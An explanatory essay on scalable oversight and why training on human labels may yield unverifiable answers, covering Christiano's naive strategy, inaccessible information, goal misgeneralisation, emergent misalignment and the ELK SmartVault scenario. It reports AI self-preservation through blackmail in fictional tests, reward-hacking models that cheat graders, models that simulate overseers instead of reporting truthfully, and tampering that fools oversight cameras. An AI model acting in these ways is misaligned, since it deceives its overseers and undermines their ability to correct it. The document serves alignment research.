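# Why training on human labels can produce answers and actions that humans cannot check

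## The naive strategy and the questions humans cannot label

AI developers train many of their systems on human judgements. People label examples, write model answers or rate the system's attempts, and training adjusts the system until its output agrees with what they provided. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. When a system becomes capable enough, people want its answers to questions they can neither answer nor check themselves. AI safety researchers call the problem of what to do then scalable oversight. The simplest proposal is to train the system on questions people can answer and hope that it also answers the others well. Whether it will is a question about ordinary machine learning, and answering it requires a few of that field's basic ideas.

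### Learning from labels

Supervised learning starts from a collection of examples, each labelled with the answer the learner should give. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes the history of one famous collection, ImageNet. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on it in 2007, using an online marketplace for small paid jobs to gather many millions of human judgements about what was in a photograph. Her team aimed for a thousand different pictures of every category, such as violins or German shepherds. ImageNet was released in 2009. A few years later, the graduate student Alex Krizhevsky trained a neural network on it that easily beat the competing image-recognition programs.

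A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Write *θ* for the parameters, *x* for a photograph and *f*(*x*; *θ*) for the network's output. Training needs a measure of how badly that output misses the label *y*, and this measure is the loss, ℓ. Over *n* labelled examples, the procedure looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

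L(*θ*) = (1/*n*) · Σ ℓ( *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ* )

The usual search method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It takes a small batch of examples, calculates which slight change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The loss formula includes the label but not the truth about the photograph, so whoever supplies the labels decides what counts as a right answer.

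A low loss on the training examples is of little use by itself, because those examples already have labels. Developers want generalisation, meaning good answers on examples that were not in the training set. They can measure it well when the test examples and the examples in use are i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), which means that every example comes from the same source and no draw affects another. Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 photographs, picked at random from the same pool as the training set, and the finished network mislabels 3% of them. If the photographs it is later used on are drawn from that pool in the same way, its error rate on them will almost certainly be between about 2.5% and 3.5%. This estimate relies only on the sampling, so the developer doesn't need to understand how the network reaches its answers.

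Once the source changes, the estimate is much less reliable. A difference between the cases in training and the cases in use is called distribution shift. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, a 2015 paper described in The Straits Times, tested a leading image network on pure static. The network labelled the noise a robin with more than 99.5% certainty, and labelled other samples "armadillo" and "peacock". Every image in its training had been a picture of something. This particular mistake was easy to catch because anyone can see that there is no robin in static.

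### The strategy as Christiano stated it

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots fit for public release. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (June 2021), he described the simplest way to get a capable AI to share what it knows. He called the strategy naive and did not claim to have originated it. He had been trying to fix it when he noticed that he had never clearly stated it.

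In the naive strategy, a developer trains one AI both to perform a task, such as making money for its owner, and to answer a wide range of questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 into the owner's bank account or what Bob is thinking right now. To train the AI to answer questions, the developer picks a subset that humans can answer reliably, collects the human answers, and uses them as labels for supervised learning. The owner then asks the AI whatever they want to know.

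Christiano's example is an AI that buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement soon, having inferred that executives of the companies have been in extensive talks over the last month. He wants the AI to tell its owner about both the coming announcement and the talks. This is different from asking the AI to explain its decision, since an explanation of one trade could be accurate and still leave out most of what the AI had worked out about the two companies. Christiano wants the two halves of the training linked, so that if the AI "knows" something and uses it to do the task well, it also uses it to answer questions well.

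A labeller could supply only some of these facts. They can easily look up yesterday's closing price, and they can eventually check whether the merger was announced. But the talks are secret, and if they collapse they may never come to light. So the training set will contain plenty of questions about prices and press releases, and few or none about what executives say to each other in private. The owner might very much want to ask about those conversations, if only to learn whether the trade relies on leaked information.

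In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), a post that explains one proposed remedy, Beth Barnes uses D for the set of questions with human labels and D′ ("D prime") for the set of questions that people care about but cannot label reliably. The naive strategy trains a model on D and relies on its answers to D′.

Barnes notes that the two sets may have different distributions. Under the naive strategy they almost certainly do, because questions are sorted into D or D′ by whether a human can answer them. Collecting more labelled questions won't remove this difference, since they would all belong to D. The developer also can't count the errors in a random sample of D′, as with the photographs, because that requires labels that nobody has.

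Christiano argues that the strategy could still work because answering honestly may be natural for an AI to learn. There may be a simple way to translate the AI's model of the world into ordinary language, and an AI that did so honestly would score well on good labels, so SGD might find it. But he worries that an AI that merely predicts what a human would answer also scores well on D, and that its answers become worthless on questions a human could not have answered alone.

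After seven years of conversations with people in machine learning, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to get smart enough models to generalise honestly. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano himself had tended to avoid the naive strategy because he feared what a model trained that way would learn, but unlike the sceptics, he wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem is hard before concluding that it is hard.

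### Accessible and inaccessible information

"Questions humans can answer reliably" is a loose description. Christiano had earlier made the distinction more carefully, calling information accessible if people can get it in either of two ways.

The first route is to check the claim directly, using other accessible information. Some claims take far more work to check than others, but for simplicity Christiano counts a claim as checkable if people can test it even once during training.

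The second route is transfer. People train a model on what they can check, and the simplest model that gets those answers right also gets right some things they never checked. A model that has learned to predict the next day by simulating the physics may still work when run for a month. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer of Christiano's idea, gives a similar example in which people come to trust a short-term weather forecaster, then extrapolate from it to test a long-term hurricane forecaster. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under both routes, so information reached by one route can be the starting point for the next step. All other information is inaccessible.

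Christiano illustrates the line with pairs of questions. In each of these, the first question is a candidate for accessible information and the second for inaccessible:

- "What will Alice say?" and "What is Alice thinking?"
- "What's on my financial statement?" and "How much money do I really have?"
- "What do I see on my computer screen?" and "Is my computer compromised?"
- "Is this argument convincing?" and "Is this argument correct?"

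The answer to the first question is usually decent evidence about the second, unless something interferes with the connection between them. For example, an intruder who controls a computer also controls what appears on its screen.

A model can contain information that nobody trained it to give, because that information helps with a task it was trained on. A model trained to predict Alice's next sentence will do better if it keeps track of her thoughts, and the loss on her sentences is enough to push it toward doing so. But this training doesn't require the model to describe those thoughts readably, which would take extra machinery to translate its internal representation into words. That step is small compared with the work already done, but without it the information isn't useful to a human.

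Transfer is the less certain of the two routes, as Christiano acknowledges when he says he doesn't know whether predictions a year ahead are accessible. Under his definition, information is accessible by transfer only if the model transfers to correct answers, or at least to answers that are real evidence. But a person who can't check the answers can't tell whether that has happened, so a fact could be accessible in Christiano's sense to people with no good reason to believe what the model tells them about it. This matters for the naive strategy because it uses checking on D and relies on transfer alone for D′.

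### Widening the set of checkable questions

So far the labels have been answers that a human wrote, but they don't have to be. Barnes points out several ways to train on questions that the labeller could not have answered unaided.

With reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a human judges them, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. The human only has to recognise a good answer, which is often much easier than producing one. With AI assistance, the human only has to recognise a good explanation of a good answer. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge; in amplification, a human breaks a question into smaller ones and hands those to AI assistants. If nobody can answer a question today but an experiment would settle it, developers can run the experiment and train on the result.

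Barnes still thinks it unlikely that the strategy, even with these extensions, covers everything a model might have learned from unsupervised training, the long first phase in which it learns from raw data without human labels. A judge's rating measures how good an answer looks to the judge. The Straits Times gives the example of an AI-written business plan that is persuasive but full of holes, and of structural calculations that seem fine for a building that will fall down in the first storm. Experiments can reveal what Alice does only under conditions that somebody is able to create. Some knowledge also doesn't come with an explanation. An experienced programmer may feel sure that a piece of code will be hard to maintain but have little to say in support, beyond a long record of being right about such things. Christiano expects AI systems to build up knowledge of this kind that amplification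 and debate will never reveal.

Paul Christiano still has doubts about human ratings. In October 2026, he called reinforcement learning from human feedback "extremely difficult to scale" and predicted that it will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026).

### A boundary that moves

The set of checkable questions in mathematics has recently grown enormously. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts it at 175,187 files, far more than a person could check by hand. Alpöge did not understand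 all of it, and neither did anyone else, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' report on the prize for the problem (2026).

People still accepted it within a day, with good reason. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Several independent programs, written in different languages, confirmed that the proof was valid. Two more tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Experts in number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement.

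Only that last item still needed human judgement. Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the claim at the top of a file, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, but not that the claim correctly states the famous problem. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and mathematicians know exactly what it should be. Nobody has a formal statement of "these executives are negotiating a merger" for a proof checker to work on.

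The boundary has moved much less outside code and mathematics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got similar results in November 2026 when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to the same article, a likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

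In both tests, experts could still tell that the work was bad, although judging it took expert time. Grading gets harder when the work is good enough that experts disagree about it. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in real workplaces may not agree on whether a task was done well, even after it is finished.

### Not knowing and not telling

The papers were probably rejected, and the evaluations useless, simply because the models aren't yet good at such work. A poor answer can also have another cause, and the naive strategy's prospects depend on distinguishing the two.

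Suppose the owner of the stock-buying AI asks two versions of it whether anything is going on between the two companies, and both answer that there is no sign of it. The first has no information about the talks. The second has inferred the talks, predicted the merger and bought the shares because of it. The owner cannot tell from the identical answers which AI is which. The first needs better data or more capability, but neither would obviously help the second, because it already has the information and its answers don't reflect it.

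Saying that the second AI "knows" about the talks means only that it has information about them that improves its performance on the task. This leaves open whether an AI has beliefs or experiences. The definition also suggests a test. If the AI repeatedly buys shares shortly before merger announcements and makes more money than luck could explain, it has information about mergers, whatever it says when asked. The test works because profit is easy to measure. An AI that gives advice on a twenty-year policy leaves no such record, and its owner may have only its answers to go on.

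## Why labels that fit many rules do not settle what a model learns

Two networks can give the same answer to every question in D and different answers to the questions in D′. If D′ holds 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to answer them, and for each there is a rule that gives those answers and also gets all of D right. ("Rule" here means any way of getting from a question to an answer, whether or not anyone could put it into words.) The labels in D can't eliminate any of these rules, which philosophers call underdetermination.

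A learner must therefore favour some rules over others before it sees any labels if it is to do anything sensible on D′. This preference is its prior. Without a prior, the learner would have no basis for choosing an answer on D′, however large D became. How well it does on D′ depends on which rules its prior favours.

### Scoring a rule

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine a prior with data. The probability of a rule *h*, given D, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that *h* gave to the labels in D. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

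score(*h*) = log₂ P(*h*) + Σ log₂ P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *h*)

Here log₂ P(*h*) is the log prior, and the sum is the log likelihood, which measures how strongly the rule predicted the labels in D. Both are measured in bits because the logarithms are to base 2. A rule with a log prior of −20 bits has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and a rule that scores one bit higher than another is twice as probable. If two rules predict the labels in D equally well, their log likelihoods are equal, so their scores differ only by the difference in their log priors.

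### Huskies on snow

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives an example in which a developer wants to classify dogs by breed. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some of the huskies in D′ are on grass. The labels in D fit the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, but they also fit the rule that a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half has a lot of white pixels. A human's prior favours the wolf rule, because people know that the name of a breed refers to the dog and not to the ground, but Barnes doubts that a neural network's prior does.

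Suppose, for illustration, that the white-pixel rule has a description length of 20 bits under the network's prior, the wolf rule has one of 30 bits, and each rule assigns probability 0.99 to its prediction.

| Labelled huskies so far | White-pixel rule (bits) | Wolf rule (bits) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20.0 | −30.0 | 1,024 to 1 for white pixels |
| 1,000 on snow | −34.5 | −44.5 | 1,024 to 1 for white pixels |
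| 1,000 on snow, 1 on grass | −41.1 | −44.5 | 10 to 1 for white pixels |
| 1,000 on snow, 2 on grass | −47.8 | −44.5 | 10 to 1 for the wolf rule |

Each rule loses 14.5 bits on the thousand snow photographs, so the odds between the rules stay at 2¹⁰ to 1. Another million such photographs would not change the odds. If the developer then shows the learner a husky on grass, and the learner weighs both rules by their probability, it will put the chance of "husky" at about 1%.

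A labelled photograph of a husky on grass favours the wolf rule, which assigned that label a probability of 0.99, while the white-pixel rule assigned it 0.01. The wolf rule therefore gains log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. Two such photographs are enough to make it more probable than the white-pixel rule, and 16 would be enough even if its prior put it 100 bits behind. A greyhound on snow would work equally well, because the white-pixel rule labels it a husky, so the example only works if D contains neither kind of photograph.

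But somebody has to supply the label. This is easy with dogs, because the developer can show a breeder a few photographs drawn at random from D′. For the stock-buying AI, the equivalent of a husky on grass would be a question about the executives' secret talks together with the correct answer, which nobody outside the talks has. More questions about closing prices and press releases would help no more than extra photographs of huskies on snow. Barnes proposes using a human prior to choose the rule, in place of the network's prior.

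### How closely gradient descent follows Bayes' rule

Gradient descent does not calculate this score, but it does optimize one of its two terms. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so lowering the average loss raises the log likelihood. The loss does not include the log prior unless a developer adds it. Many do add a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, which is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior on each one. But this is a prior over parameter values, and nobody knows how to convert it into a penalty in bits for "wolf-like dog".

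The rest of the preference comes from the architecture, the starting values, the step size and the length of training. Christiano calls the resulting prior somewhat strange. Training may produce the network with the smallest parameters, or the one that SGD finds most easily, and he sees no reason to think either comes close to what a sensible person would believe after studying D.

An ideal Bayesian also keeps every rule under consideration, so the wolf rule is still available when the two photographs arrive, whereas training produces a single network. If that network relies on white pixels, later training on grass photographs has to build a wolf detector out of whatever the network already contains, and the arithmetic above doesn't cover how long that takes.

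### Same accuracy, different networks

If training simply returned the highest-scoring rule, repeating it on the same data would return the same rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested this with ImageNet. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the starting parameters. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

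On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 percentage points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on degraded ones. On pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed 51% of the time, compared with about 25% on ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images was more accurate, but its training was still underspecified.

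Most of the drop from 76% to 20% affected all 50 copies alike, partly because pixelation destroys information and perhaps partly because networks with the same design share most of their prior. Chance explains only the differences between copies. The prior therefore behaves like a strong shared preference with some random variation, and an i.i.d. test detects neither.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the problem of many rules fitting D equally well from a worse one, in which the wrong rule fits D better than the right one. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink conveyed some of the doctors' judgement, which might not be evident from the skin in the picture. In such a case, every additional labelled example strengthens the evidence for the wrong rule, and enough of them will outweigh even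 a good prior.

Agents that learn to act can fail in a similar way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10. In training the coin was always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

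In a follow-up experiment with the maze version of the task, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the training had favoured colour over shape.

The repair took about as few changed examples as the husky arithmetic suggests. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin varied only within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found it anywhere. This is encouraging because those agents had never trained with a coin in the middle of a level. But another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues fits the arithmetic badly. They put cheese in the upper right corner, then let its position vary within a larger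 and larger region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, long after location had stopped being a perfect predictor of the reward. One possible reason is that a third rule, "go to the corner, then look around for cheese", also fits that training quite well.

### Does a bad prior hurt honest answers more?

Christiano thinks a mismatched prior is probably a safety problem even if every neural network has one, because it may not affect honest and dangerous AIs equally. He argues that it may do more harm on some kinds of questions than on others, and that an agent with a simple goal may never have to answer the kinds where it does most harm.

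Christiano's argument starts from how broad a network's prior is. In theory, a broad enough prior scores at most a fixed number of bits worse than any other prior a computer could calculate, so with enough data the two reach the same conclusions. With limited data, though, that fixed number matters, and there is a shortcut around it. Christiano imagines a programming language in which every character has to be repeated ten times, so that a program of, say, 1,000 characters takes 10,000. But a programmer could first write an interpreter for a better language, which might take 2,000 characters, and then add the program at its normal length, for a total of 3,000. The shortest explanation of the data then contains a better prior, in the form of the interpreter's language.

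Christiano expects something similar when people train powerful networks. The easiest way for a network to predict well may be to contain a system that reasons about the world, and he thinks the simplest good systems of this kind will be goal-directed. How such a system behaves on D′ depends on its goal. The goal might be a narrow version of "make good predictions" that covers only the questions people can score. It might also be unrelated to prediction, in which case the system predicts well only while doing so serves the goal, and may stop once nobody can check. He considers both possibilities huge obstacles in theory, but says it is unclear how serious they are in practice.

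Suppose the stock-buying AI starts out with mistaken ideas about how mergers come about. It loses money, and training corrects the mistake. Every trade eventually gets a label, its profit or loss, so an AI trained only for profit has relatively little D′. An AI that must also tell its owner about secret talks gets the same corrections to its model of mergers, but none to the way it turns that model into answers about the talks. So the claim about honest answers seems right that there is an asymmetry, but most of it comes from which outputs get feedback. It would exist even if networks had no special tendency to learn simple goals.

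The asymmetry also puts honesty at only a limited disadvantage. If the same AI learns both tasks, it already has the market knowledge, and the prior only has to determine how it translates that knowledge into words. An agent with a simple goal also faces unlabelled questions. For example, an AI planning twenty years ahead to maximise a bank balance has to judge outcomes that have never happened, and it gets no more feedback on them than an honest forecaster does.

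CoinRun is a small-scale illustration. The agent's skill at getting through levels transferred because their layout varied constantly in training, but its pursuit of the coin did not transfer because the coin's position never varied. We would expect this pattern from Christiano's argument, although the agent was not answering questions.

### Narrow training, broad change

The networks in these experiments had no information about what people mean by "husky" or "coin". A language model, by contrast, has already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing before a developer trains it on human judgements, and this pretraining becomes part of its prior for everything it learns later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) criticises the common assumption that pretraining leaves a relatively neutral base for later training to shape, and presents evidence that pretraining text about AI affects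 how a model later behaves. A prior like this should make human concepts easy for later training to use. Researchers have learned a lot about which concepts are easy to use in this way by fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further on a small data set.

The best-known result came about by accident in 2025, when Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One advised a bored user to try taking random expired medications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the researchers found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions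 and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

Those 6,000 examples fit the rule "write insecure code", but they also fit "harm the user whenever you can" and plenty of rules in between. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the broadly misaligned solution more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow alternative, using one model and one data set of risky financial advice. They varied the learning schedule, which controls how large the training steps are at each stage. No schedule produced a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere.

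In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then showed that training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

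Wang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the broad behaviour is "easy to specify" because the model already has some representation of it. They also repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. So the effect can't come only from fine-tuning weakening the model's safety training.

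Researchers still disagree about why the broad rule is easy to learn. One explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is close to Bayes' rule. The model treats bad advice as evidence about the kind of author who would write it, and shifts towards that author on every topic. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. When Nadaf removed a similar set of directions from a smaller model throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the removal may have blocked more than a persona.

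The comparison with educational code has not replicated everywhere either. In Nadaf's own runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the "educational" version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This is the opposite of what the inference account predicts, although the results come from a single small model and the rates were low overall.

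Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each network, but the pattern held across many layers. They also rewrote the training data in a different format, turning advice into code and code into advice, without changing the content. This cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. If the model were simply inferring that the data had a malicious author, the format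 should matter much less.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the persona directions in four models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did.

The exact rates deserve some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. But the persona researchers and their critics both use the model's state before fine-tuning to predict how far a behaviour will spread. This agreement matters for the naive strategy because that state should determine the spread if a prior is choosing among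 rules that fit the labels equally well. The spread can also be quite regular. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the rate of unsafe behaviour inside the training domain often predicted the rate outside it.

The rest of the training set also affects which rule a model learns. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect on their own could teach small models an unwanted behaviour once the researchers mixed in clean ones. They attribute this to two features that always occurred together in the original examples, which left it unclear which feature went with the behaviour. The clean examples separated the two, like the husky on grass, but here the separation helped the model learn the wrong thing. Screening individual examples therefore does not determine how a model will generalise,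 as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

### When models generalise as intended

Broad generalisation can also help developers. If training on a few thousand bad answers about cars can make a model worse in general, a modest amount of good training might improve it just as broadly. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and the examples didn't have to be about ethics.

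In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of fictional scenarios that threatened its goals or its existence. The company later blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on examples of safe behaviour in similar scenarios had only a small effect. Training on conversations in which the model gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked much better, although these look quite unlike the test because Claude itself is in no danger. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved its conduct as much as a data set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test.

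The model went from advising other people well to behaving well itself. Its developers intended it to learn this rule, but other rules also fitted its training data. Optimists about the naive strategy hope for this kind of generalization, and weak-to-strong experiments, which train a strong model on a weaker one's labels, measure how often it happens. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows how the same project could have gone wrong. After it trained on artificial scenarios like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in other situations.

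Training a model to cheat doesn't always make it behave badly elsewhere, either. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot, just as the ordinary model did. When the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do. The model had apparently learned something like "do whatever the grader rewards", which could look harmless or dangerous depending on the test.

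Context can make a similar difference when researchers control it directly. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to cheat while playing a character called Competitor, and the cheating mostly stayed with that character. The researchers repeated the experiment after training the character's ordinary writing to match the model's default style, and a measure of how much the cheating was confined to the character fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

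In nearly all of these studies, researchers could tell a good answer from a bad one, so they found out which rule a model had learned by asking it questions whose answers they could judge. When they can't judge the answers, they can sometimes catch a wrong rule in other ways. Qureshi, introducing a podcast conversation with Owain Evans, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who said they might invest in Anthropic, the company that makes it, but not to users who mentioned Google or OpenAI. Nobody knows the true probability, so labels could not have revealed the bias. Researchers could detect it because the company a user mentioned should not have affected the estimate.

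## Why a model may learn to predict the human's answer

People wrote every label in D, so a model that predicts what they would write gets all of D right. The white-pixel rule fit D only because D happened to contain no husky on grass, and a different set of photographs would have shown that the rule was wrong. Adding more human labels can't reveal that a model is predicting human labels, because it predicts the new ones correctly too.

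If the AI that inferred the secret merger talks has learned to predict the human's answer, it will tell its owner that there is no sign of any talks, because a labeller who sees only press releases and closing prices would say that.

### The honest reporter and the human simulator

An honest reporter is a model that translates the information it has into answers, while a human simulator answers by predicting what the human labeller would say. The two give the same answers where the labeller is right, but different answers where the labeller would be mistaken and the model has better information, which could happen often in D′.

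Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls honest reporting the "intended policy", where a policy is any rule for choosing outputs. It contrasts this with the "instrumental policy", which gives whatever answer its training will score best. When the score is agreement with human labels, the instrumental policy behaves as a human simulator. If a developer instead used people's ratings of the answers, or a check that the answers are consistent with one another, the instrumental policy would switch to whatever earned high ratings or passed the check, while an honest reporter would answer as before. Christiano has also described the instrumental policy as a substitution, in which the model replaces the owner's question with the question of which answer would most please the person training it. The model would still make a substitution under a new scoring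 method, though the substituted question would change.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever they see a strawberry there. The developer wants the AI to learn "strawberry", but the training cases also fit "anything that makes the second person think of a strawberry" and "anything that gets the button pressed". A realistic plastic strawberry satisfies the concept about the person's thoughts, while a small robot that presses the button satisfies only the one about the button. A human simulator has learned about the person's judgement, whereas an instrumental policy may have learned about the button. The AI can't find out which concept the developer meant by trying them, because if it puts the plastic strawberry on the pedestal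 and the person presses the button, the result supports the wrong concept.

Christiano also distinguishes the instrumental policy from deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to achieve some other goal, such as gaining influence later. A model following the instrumental policy may have no such goal. It has learned to score well, and it gives honest answers only while they score well.

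### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes this worry precise with a scenario. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate well, so an AI operates it. The main part of the AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose video looks good to people. This search can favour plans that fool people, but the problem with answers arises even for a single plan.

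Some plans end with the diamond on its pedestal. Others end with a fake on the pedestal, or with a hacked camera that shows a diamond whatever is in the room. The videos may be identical. But to predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the real one was gone, the predictor needed information about the hacking. It therefore has latent knowledge of the hacking, in the sense that it has information that improves its predictions. The problem of getting a model to report this knowledge is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

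Christiano and colleagues first try the naive strategy. They add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To get reliable labels, they have a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways that people notice at once. The cases with the weak AI make up D, and the plans of a much stronger AI supply D′. At first sight they find it plausible that the reporter will learn to put into words what the predictor has inferred.

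### Two reporters and two Bayes nets

To describe how the strategy could fail, they assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for something that can take different values, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net specifies how probable each value of the second is, given the first. Together, these probabilities determine how probable every combination of values is. Inference means fixing the values one has observed and calculating how probable the values of the other nodes then are.

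The predictor takes the footage so far and the proposed actions as given, then infers everything else, including the rest of the video. Its nodes don't have to match anything that people have words for. The people's net has nodes for things like diamonds and robbers. The people infer the values of these nodes from the full video and the actions, then use the relevant ones to answer the question.

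An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the values the predictor has inferred into values for the nodes in the human's model. Suppose the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The reporter searches the points for the diamond, then picks the human description that covers its location.

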